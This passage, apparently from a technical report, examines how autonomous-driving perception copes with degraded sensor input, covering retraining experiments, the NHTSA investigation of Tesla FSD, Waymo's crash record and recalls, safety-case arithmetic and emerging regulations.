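Closed-loop scores can also be misleading. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that across eight models, the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used simulator benchmark, had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the vehicle spent standing still. A car that gets stuck can therefore earn a high comfort score.

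### Driving after training on corrupted images

To test a remedy, Lambertenghi and colleagues made one corrupted copy of each training image, choosing the corruption and severity at random. They then trained the camera model further on both the original and corrupted images. They alternated between the original and retrained models on the full street and drove each model three times in each condition.

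| Condition | Original, completed | How the original failed | Retrained, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | Left the road once, collided once | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | Oversteered twice, collided once | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | Collided three times | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | Oversteered twice, collided once | 3 of 3 |

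The original model completed every drive in normal conditions but only 1 of 12 in the other conditions. In two of its three drives in sun glare, it collided within about the first 65 metres. Its success in normal conditions did not show that it could handle degraded images.

The retrained model completed all 12 drives in degraded conditions. If the two models were equally likely to finish and every drive was independent, a difference this large in the retrained model's favour would occur by chance in about one in 200,000 such experiments. The drives were probably not independent, because the same patch of mud or position of the sun may have affected all three drives in a condition. If each condition is counted as a single trial instead, the retrained model finished all its drives in four out of four conditions and the original in none, which would have a 1 in 70 chance of happening if the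 models were equally likely to succeed.

The retrained model could still have a high failure rate. It succeeded in all 12 drives, but if the drives were independent, the calculation behind the 3/n bound puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 22% per drive, at 95% confidence. For a single condition, with three drives, the limit is 63%. The 12 drives covered only 5.4 kilometres in total.

The researchers had also trained both models on the test street, using data collected in autumn. They tested in winter, when different cars were parked there, so the models could not simply repeat a memorised path, but they could still rely on familiar buildings and kerbs. Since this helped both models, it doesn't explain the difference between them, but the improvement might be smaller on an unfamiliar street.

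The experiment also lacked a control model with the same amount of extra training on clear images. The retrained model steered more smoothly and stayed closer to the reference path even in normal conditions, so some of its improvement may have come from longer training rather than from the corruptions.

Fu and colleagues trained one planner with blurred and darkened images and another on clear images only. Their comparison helps to separate the effect of the degraded images from that of longer training, though it used a different kind of model and only recordings. After imitation training, the planner trained only on clear images lost an average of 2.20 points under blur and darkness, while the other lost 0.38. Longer training cannot account for that difference, because both planners had 128 passes.

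Some of the street conditions were not new to the retrained model. Its training images included synthetic glare and raindrops, as well as splatter effects that somewhat resemble mud. Wet ground is the strongest test of an unfamiliar condition because none of the training corruptions directly imitates a wet road. It was also the only degraded condition in which the original model completed a drive.

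The original model completed its drive with synthetic raindrops at the highest severity but failed all three drives with real ones. The synthetic test used a shorter route that began 70 metres further along the street, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, a developer who relied on the synthetic test would have overestimated how well the model handles real raindrops. Training on a wide mix of corruptions apparently helped with real raindrops, although synthetic raindrops were a poor test of how the original model would cope with them.

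The street test also covered only part of safe driving. The camera model steered but did not control speed, so neither version could have braked for a child stepping out from between the parked cars.

### Retraining in simulation

Members of the same group had already tried retraining in a simulator. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) used a DAVE-2 network that controlled both steering and speed. The network drove on two new roads with corrupted images while a conventional controller, given the exact course of the road, calculated the correct commands. They then trained the network for one pass over this data and tested it on other roads, in weather generated by the simulator. The table gives the percentage of roads it completed.

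| Simulated condition | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64 | 78 |
| Dawn | 57 | 64 |
| Dark and overcast | 50 | 85 |
| Rain | 42 | 78 |
| Snow | 35 | 78 |
| Moonlight | 21 | 78 |
| Starlight | 21 | 78 |
| Fog | 14 | 57 |

The paper reports 5% for dark and overcast conditions before retraining, but the seven failures it lists imply 50%. It describes 15 test roads, but its percentages fit 14. If the correct figures are 50% and 14 roads, the network completed 34 of 98 drives in the seven altered conditions before retraining and 73 afterwards.

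This study had no control for extra training either, and the 14-point improvement in normal conditions suggests that training on new roads helped. The network could also learn to recover from its own mistakes, because the controller calculated correct commands wherever the original network had taken the car. The Passat experiment reused existing recordings, so learning to recover can't explain its result.

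Results from one simulator may not carry over to another. The researchers trained versions of the network for two simulators and, in a separate test, applied the same snow filter to both. The network completed 30% of its drives in one simulator and 96% in the other. The researchers attribute such differences mainly to how the simulators model the car's movement.

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion …*, combined training on faults with a new way of merging sensor data. They trained a driving model with eight types of camera fault and five types of LiDAR fault, and their software recorded which parts of each input it had damaged and how badly. The model learned from these records which parts of the data to rely on, so it could ignore a muddy corner of the image and still use the rest.

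They tested it in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. TransFuser is an established model that also combines cameras and LiDAR.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| LiDAR | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The new model did better in all three cases, but each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, so no single difference is clearly larger than chance variation. Tao and colleagues designed the comparison to test their fusion method, and it doesn't isolate the effect of training with faults. They also don't report scores for undamaged sensors, so the results don't show how much performance each model lost.

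The test routes were new. The fault types were the same as in training, though some were more severe. For 12 of the 13 types, the model's estimate of unreliability rose to at least 3.2 times its normal level. For the other, a shift in colour, it rose by only about 10%. The researchers did not test separately whether colour shifts impaired driving, but in the earlier tests of Baidu's Apollo software, a similar fault made the car mistake a yellow traffic light for green.

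## Crash investigations and fleet records

Researchers chose the conditions in all the tests described so far. Crash records come from conditions that vehicles met on public roads, so they can show whether degraded input plays a part in real accidents. They are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody can repeat a crash with clear air and a clean lens to see whether it would still happen.

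### The investigation of Tesla

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras to sense the road, while the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. On 17 October 2024, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility, in response to four crash reports. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

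On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is usually the final stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA typically finishes this stage within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, but NHTSA's documents confirm the main facts.

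When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed software to detect when the cameras' view was no longer clear enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges that this software fails to detect the problem and warn the driver appropriately. This allegation is narrower than a claim that FSD cannot perceive its surroundings in fog.

NHTSA lists nine crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, with one death and one injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

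NHTSA also writes that in "each of these crashes" FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. That sentence follows a remark about additional crashes that Tesla's answers had revealed, so it may not apply to all nine. According to Electrek, the fatal crash killed a pedestrian.

That crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency has concerns about both the original and the updated software, and is examining six more recent incidents.

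### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The table shows some of them. The later deadlines come from an extension that NHTSA granted on 6 August, recorded in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

| No. | What Tesla has to supply | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Monthly mileage since July 2024, by driving mode and vehicle model | 12 August |
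| 4 | All material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" | 23 September |
| 5 | Validation in poor visibility before and after the switch to cameras alone | 23 September |
| 8 | Maximum distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | 12 August |
| 14 | Reasons for changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing its chime | 12 August |
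| 15 | Size of the data sets behind the warning software, and how many examples show fog, glare or dust | 12 August |
| 16 | Changes made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility | 23 September |

Tesla had given NHTSA "Radar Saves Us" earlier in the investigation. The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes. Its contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but the title alone is weak evidence for that.

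Requests 5 and 15 bear most directly on whether Tesla relied on normal data. Request 15 covers the training, validation and test sets separately, but only for the warning software, which judges visibility. If that software's test set contained hardly any dust, for example, a high score would be almost no evidence that the software works in dust. Evidence of how Tesla validated FSD as a whole in fog or glare would have to come from request 5.

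NHTSA also asked about 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and the investigation seems to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall. Much of the material may stay confidential. Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so NHTSA published no version of it (*Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025).

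### Tesla's case for cameras alone

"Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," Musk wrote in messages to Electrek's editor, adding that cameras alone were more likely to be safe than cameras with radar. When the two sensors disagree, the software has to choose which to rely on. If the cameras are nearly always right, a radar that reports objects that aren't there may cause more errors than it prevents.

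The tests of Baidu's Apollo software give this some support, since LiDAR faults caused far more violations than camera faults. An extra sensor can add failures if the software depends on it. However, the tests did not include radar or compare Apollo with a camera-only version.

Musk's claim is about overall safety, and it could be true in clear weather without being true in glare. In the earlier example that split risk by conditions, each million trials produced 9.8 failures in normal conditions and 20 in degraded ones. If adding radar raised failures in normal conditions by 20%, that would be about 2 more per million trials. The vehicle would still be safer overall if radar prevented more than a tenth of the failures in degraded conditions. To settle the question, Tesla would need failure rates for both conditions, with and without radar.

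Musk also conceded to Electrek that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek disputes this and says Musk did not respond when its editor pointed to existing radar models.

Tesla has also tried to improve the cameras. In an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Better processing of the sensor's raw signal could plausibly help with glare, where the camera receives too much light. It can do less about thick fog or dust, which block much of the light from a distant car before it reaches the lens.

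### Nine crashes and an unknown number of safe miles

The investigation gives strong evidence that degraded input is a practical problem. NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common, and in the crashes it reviewed, FSD, which is on sale to the public, gave drivers little or no warning of these conditions. The warning software presumably judges visibility from the same camera images that FSD uses to find other vehicles. If so, both are likely to fail when the images are degraded, just as two perception systems can both fail in fog.

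It is harder to say how often this happens. NHTSA started from crashes, so its list leaves out every drive on which the software gave a timely warning and the driver took over. The list also doesn't show how far FSD has driven in poor visibility without crashing. Nine crashes would be alarming over a million miles of fog and glare, but might compare well with human drivers over a billion. Tesla's answer to Request 2 won't settle this, because NHTSA asked for mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather.

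The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, NHTSA says it found numerous Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes.

Outsiders can check little of this. In 99.9% of its crash reports, Tesla redacts the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, according to Electrek. The Washington Post sued for such records. According to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026), a federal judge ruled that the descriptions and version data may stay confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the operating-area data would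 do harm.

The cause of each crash is uncertain too. Unlike the Apollo tests, the investigation has no fault-free runs for comparison, and FSD might have missed some of the vehicles ahead even in clear air. Every car also had a driver who should have braked, and an attentive driver might have avoided some of the crashes despite the late warning.

The nine crashes also provide little evidence about ordinary rain or darkness. NHTSA limits the investigation to conditions that the vehicle can't clear on its own, and notes that wipers and headlights may handle general rain and darkness.

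### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis with no driver on board. Its record is a better basis for estimating risk because the company can count both its crashes and its miles. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

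Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate totals in the table follow.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain the difference in injury crashes. Based on 185 crashes, the true reduction would be between about 79% and 84% if random variation were the only source of error. The range for serious injuries is wider, about 85% to 99%, because it is based on only three crashes. Neither range allows for errors in the human benchmark.

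The record is weaker evidence about deaths, because it covers about 437 million kilometres, well short of the 750 million without a fatal accident that the earlier calculation for Germany required.

An independent study also found fewer crashes, though it used older data and a different measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities combined. In Austin, however, the cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

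### What the average can hide

Waymo's headline figures combine all weather and sensor conditions, so they could look good even if performance were poor in degraded conditions that make up a small share of the driving. Suppose, for illustration, that degraded conditions account for 2% of Waymo's miles and 25 of its 185 injury crashes. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have 20 or 21 injury crashes over that distance, so Waymo would be roughly 20% worse than the average human driver in those conditions. It would be 84% better the rest of the time, and its overall reduction in injury crashes would still be 82%.

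A fair comparison would also need a separate human benchmark for fog and glare, since they make driving harder for people too. If human drivers crashed at three times their usual rate in those conditions, they would have about 62 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's 25 would be about 60% fewer. To tell these cases apart, Waymo would have to record visibility and sensor state throughout each trip, not only when a car crashes.

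By Waymo's count, Phoenix and Los Angeles account for 59% of the miles and Atlanta for 3%. None of the five areas regularly has much snow, so the record can't support a claim about driving in a northern winter. Phoenix and Los Angeles have plenty of low sun, and Phoenix has dust storms, so the record probably includes some of the conditions in the Tesla investigation. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

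The average also covers many software versions. Retraining can change how a model handles degraded images, so millions of safe miles driven with old versions are weaker evidence about the newest one.

The two companies differ in too many ways to serve as a test of Tesla's cameras alone against Waymo's mix of cameras, LiDAR and radar. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and they drive without human supervision. FSD works on a much wider range of roads, with a driver who may correct its mistakes. Tesla also has a favourable average, judging by CarScoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026).

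### Closed freeway lanes

A fleet with a good average can still have a serious weakness in an uncommon situation. In November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

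On 19 November, Waymo filed two voluntary recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct the traffic. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Both recalls meant changing the software. By late November, Waymo had updated it for directed traffic but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

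Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites the recall notice, which reports that at least eight cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

None of these accounts mentions bad weather or a broken sensor, so the incidents are not evidence about fog or sensor faults. The notice describes cars that failed to recognise and avoid closed lanes, a problem that falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. The incidents do show that software can fail in unusual conditions even after a great deal of successful driving.

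Waymo's crash comparison could not have revealed the problem, because its data ended in June, before these incidents. Waymo explained at the time that an earlier edition, with data through December 2025, used human crash rates for surface streets rather than freeways. Including the 11 closed-lane incidents would not have changed the count of injury crashes, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

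## What safety cases and standards ask for

Crash records become available only once vehicles are on the road. To judge a vehicle before then, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and divides it into smaller claims until engineers can test or analyse each one directly.

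### From a crash to a missed frame

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out a safety argument for perception models. Earlier safety cases made a top-level claim about crashes and a lower-level claim about detector accuracy, but did not show how detector accuracy affects crashes. The top-level claim in the new argument is that the probability of a crash caused by misperception is below a given limit. The argument assumes that everything else in the vehicle works as designed, so the developer would have to account for a failing camera separately.

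The researchers divide this limit among "hazardous misperception patterns", each of which pairs a traffic situation with the perception errors that would make it dangerous. They reserve part of the limit for hazards that nobody has listed. For each pattern i, the crash probability is at most

$$P_i \le h_i\,c_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,m_{ij}$$

Here h is how often the situation arises, w is the share of these situations in which condition j (such as heavy rain) holds, m is the chance of a dangerous series of errors in that condition, and c is the chance that the errors end in a crash. The sum extends the earlier split between normal and degraded driving to any number of conditions.

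The worked example is a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The detector is PointPillars, a LiDAR model, and the test data come from KITTI, a dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight.

1. Physics and simulation show that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds causes a crash. At ten frames a second, that is five frames.
2. The tracking software loses a car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.
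3. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 uncrowded frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. With an allowance for sampling error, the upper limits are 6.7% and 11.0%.
4. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is at most 1 in 87,000 for an uncrowded approach and 1 in 485 for a crowded one.
5. Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, the limit is about 1 in 10,000 per approach.

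Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres and a crash whenever the detector misses 14 or more frames. Their final limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second of driving. The paper does not convert this limit to distance, but it would allow one crash every 5,000 kilometres. The true crash rate could be far lower, because several assumptions are deliberately pessimistic.

Crowded scenes account for 89% of this limit, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, because 67 frames leave a lot of uncertainty. If 1,479 crowded frames had given the same miss rate, the overall limit for the same detector would have been almost nine times lower.

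### Where a held-out score fits

A held-out score belongs in the third step, but an ordinary one can't be used there unchanged. It has to count the dangerous error, here a missed car directly ahead, instead of averaging over all objects, and the test frames have to come from the situation and condition named in the claim.

| What the safety case needs | Evidence in the example | Support from a held-out score |
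|---|---|---|
| A complete list of hazards | Left open | None |
| Frequency of the situation | Assumed, once every 500 metres | None |
| Number of misses that cause a crash | Physics and simulation | None |
| Frequency of each condition | Share of test frames | Only if the test data are a fair sample of driving |
| Misses per frame in each condition | Counts on matching test frames | Yes, for conditions in the test data |
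| Independence of misses in different frames | Assumed | None |
| Other components working as designed | Assumed | None |

Suppose 2% of the approaches take place in fog. Without any test in fog, the limit on m for fog is 1, so by the earlier bound R ≤ r_n + q, the overall limit rises from 1 in 10,000 approaches to about 1 in 50. If a test then shows that the detector misses the car in 20% of foggy frames, that rate is three times the 6.7% limit for uncrowded scenes, but the chance of 14 or more misses is about 17,000 times as high, at 1 in 5.

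These calculations assume that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual-looking cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, the detector misses some cars in every frame and others in none. The chance of a dangerous approach is then the miss rate per frame, up to 6.7% instead of 1 in 87,000. Dirt on a sensor could have a similar effect.

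Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, automate part of estimating crash risk from missed detections. Their method uses labelled data to estimate a range for the detector's error probability in each state of the car, then calculates a cautious estimate of how likely automatic braking is to prevent a collision. They prove that this estimate is cautious with high probability. It was cautious in simulation, where simpler methods were sometimes too optimistic. The method needs labelled data from the conditions in which the car will drive.

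### What the voluntary standards leave open

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions such as low sun, test the system in scenarios that contain them, and watch for new ones after release. The standard also suggests translating an acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for its components. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) criticises the standard for being vague about how to do this.

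ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, concentrates on data and tools. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists poor performance in scenarios that the training data do not represent among the risks the specification addresses. But Werling and colleagues point out that the specification assumes somebody has already set the performance targets for the AI component. A developer could therefore follow it and still not know what miss rate in fog is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but also sets no numerical pass mark.

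Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm want to turn such general guidance into measurable requirements for datasets. A developer might specify how much data to collect in each country, type of weather and level of light. The developer can then use optimisation to choose the next recording trip, aiming to fill the most gaps in the fewest kilometres.

After release, many developers use a "data flywheel": they flag wrong predictions from vehicles in use, correct the labels, retrain the model and release it again. This works only for errors that a person or system notices. If every sensor misses a cyclist in fog, there may be nothing to flag. Filling a quota of foggy recordings shows only that the dataset contains fog, so the developer still has to measure how often the model fails in those conditions.

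### How BMW derives a failure rate

Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The system has to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would. The numbers in their examples are illustrative, but BMW used the method itself.

In one example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car encounters this situation once every 50 hours, and 10% of collisions would be fatal. To keep deaths from this hazard to one per billion hours, the system can fail in at most 1 in 2 million encounters. Staging millions of encounters on a test track is impractical, so the engineers test the components separately and combine the results in a simulation.

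To find out which conditions matter, they vary several at once. The paper compares two test plans for measuring the distance at which a sensor detects the blocking vehicle. In 100 trials that changed one factor at a time, the vehicle's angle seemed to make no difference. In 96 trials that covered every combination of four factors, the angle mattered, and its effect depended on the speed of the approaching car. The data came from a known formula in which the angle has no effect at low speed and a large effect at high speed. Similarly, a developer who tests fog only at low speed, and high speed only in clear air, could miss a dangerous combination of fog and high speed.

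In the first simulation, the rate of severe injuries from this one hazard was more than seven times the rate for human drivers from all hazards combined. The main cause was the car's speed, so the engineers in the example limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes, instead of retraining its perception models.

### Binding rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified treaty members of draft UN Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It becomes binding six months later, in late January 2027, on the members that accept it, unless more than a fifth of all members object. A parallel technical regulation under another treaty, to which the United States belongs, takes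 effect only through each country's own rules.

Both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, examines a draft of the technical regulation. Manufacturers would have to state the weather and lighting in which the system is meant to work, and authorities could demand further tests. But the draft set no numerical performance requirements, so a manufacturer whose system drives in fog would itself have to justify the system's failure rate.

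China combines a safety case with mandatory tests. Its standard GB 44721-2026 covers Level 3 systems, which may prompt a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their operating conditions. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver (The Standard, *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*). It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 (Yicai Global, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported the release of the final text on 1 September.

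The Chinese draft required validation tests with failure scenarios, complex traffic and vulnerable road users, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). Failure scenarios do test the system under degraded conditions, but passing one with a dead sensor would be weak evidence that the system can handle fog, in which the sensor still delivers plausible data.

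The European Union has a binding regulation on automated driving, 2022/1426, which the European Commission has amended. The United States had no equivalent federal rule as of March 2026. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Detecting degradation and slowing down

A manufacturer can also decide that its perception model doesn't have to work in fog. The vehicle then has to recognise fog and rely on another sensor, slow down, hand over to a driver or stop. In one example, a traffic-jam system like BMW's does not operate in rain. If rain starts, it asks the driver to take over, and it stops in its lane if the driver does not respond.

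This approach competes with both fault-aware training and targeted augmentation, and its effect is easy to write down. Let d be the share of degraded trials that the vehicle detects in time and r_f the failure rate during its fallback response, such as slowing down. The total failure rate becomes

$$R=(1-q)\,r_n+q\,\big[d\,r_f+(1-d)\,r_d\big]$$

In the earlier example, degraded driving caused 20 failures per million trials. If the vehicle's monitor detects 95% of degraded trials and the vehicle fails in 1 of 10,000 fallbacks, that drops to about 3 per million. If the monitor also reacts in 1% of normal trials, about a third of its alarms are false, and each false alarm may slow or stop the car unnecessarily.

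About 60 independent degraded trials without a miss are enough to demonstrate a detection rate of 95%. But the developer also has to know how often the model fails when the monitor misses a problem. To keep those failures to 1 per 100,000 trials overall, the model may fail in at most 1 of 100 undetected cases. Showing this takes about 300 undetected cases without a failure. If the monitor misses 1 in 20, collecting them takes about 6,000 degraded trials, as many as the developer would need without a monitor. The developer needs fewer trials only if they can show that the model does no worse when the monitor misses the problem, which is doubtful if the model and the monitor use the same images.

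The monitor also has to react quickly. At 130 km/h, a car covers 36 metres a second. If it enters a fog bank with 50 metres of visibility and the monitor needs two seconds of images, the car travels 72 metres before the monitor responds.

Slowing down helps because the car then needs less warning. Leaving out the margin for control errors, Werling and colleagues calculate the necessary detection distance for a stationary obstacle as

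$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}+v\,T$$

where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and T the reaction delay. With their deceleration of 7 m/s² and an assumed delay of half a second, the car needs 28 metres at 60 km/h but only 9 metres at 30 km/h. A detector whose range in fog has shrunk to 15 metres could therefore be adequate at the lower speed. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the distance at 60 km/h rises to 55 metres. Rain can shorten the detection range and lengthen the braking distance at the same time, so engineers who model the two separately may underestimate the risk.

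Relying on another sensor works best when the sensors fail independently. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a camera, a LiDAR and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. The researchers add one to the number of misses and two to the number of trials, which gives failure probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is

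$$p_1p_2(1-p_3)+p_1(1-p_2)p_3+(1-p_1)p_2p_3+p_1p_2p_3\approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

The first three terms cover failures of exactly two sensors, and the last covers a failure of all three. Testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 encounters to support the same figure. But the same paper gives an example of failures that are not independent, since radar and LiDAR can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background. It recommends training the channels on separate data and splitting the test results by any identifiable shared cause of failure. Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that separate data may not help much by itself.

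The fallback must also work in the conditions that trigger it. Werling and colleagues describe a car that detects a steering problem and tries to stop. If a slippery road caused the problem, the brakes will be less effective too, and the car may still crash.

Recent measurements of detection are mixed. The 2026 driving model by Tao and colleagues responded strongly to most sensor faults but hardly at all to a shift in colour. Those results are averages, but a detection rate also depends on the developer's alarm threshold and how many false alarms are acceptable. The Tesla investigation centres on late or missing warnings on public roads.

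### What a robustly trained model would add

In the structure proposed by Salay and colleagues, robust training can lower m, the chance of a dangerous series of errors in a given condition. If misses are independent, halving the miss rate in fog from 20% to 10% per frame would reduce the chance of 14 or more misses in an approach from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 1,200. If the detector instead misses certain cars in every frame, halving the miss rate would only halve the chance of a dangerous approach.

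To claim either benefit, the developer needs to test the model on recordings of real fog that were kept out of training, and count the errors that matter in the hazardous situation. The number of foggy images used in training does not show how well the model learned from them. Cleaveland and colleagues note that neither better training nor monitoring during driving guarantees correct predictions.

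Robust training also leaves most of the table above unchanged. It provides no evidence about how often fog occurs, whether the list of hazards is complete or whether the brakes work on a wet road. But it can make a monitor's misses less dangerous by lowering r_d, so a developer may have good reason to use both robust training and a monitor.

After each retraining, the developer has to measure the model's errors again. Salay and colleagues designed their safety case so that retraining changes only these measurements and the limits calculated from them, not the test sets or the rest of the argument. To keep repeated tuning from making the results too optimistic, Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the development team's access to the validation data.
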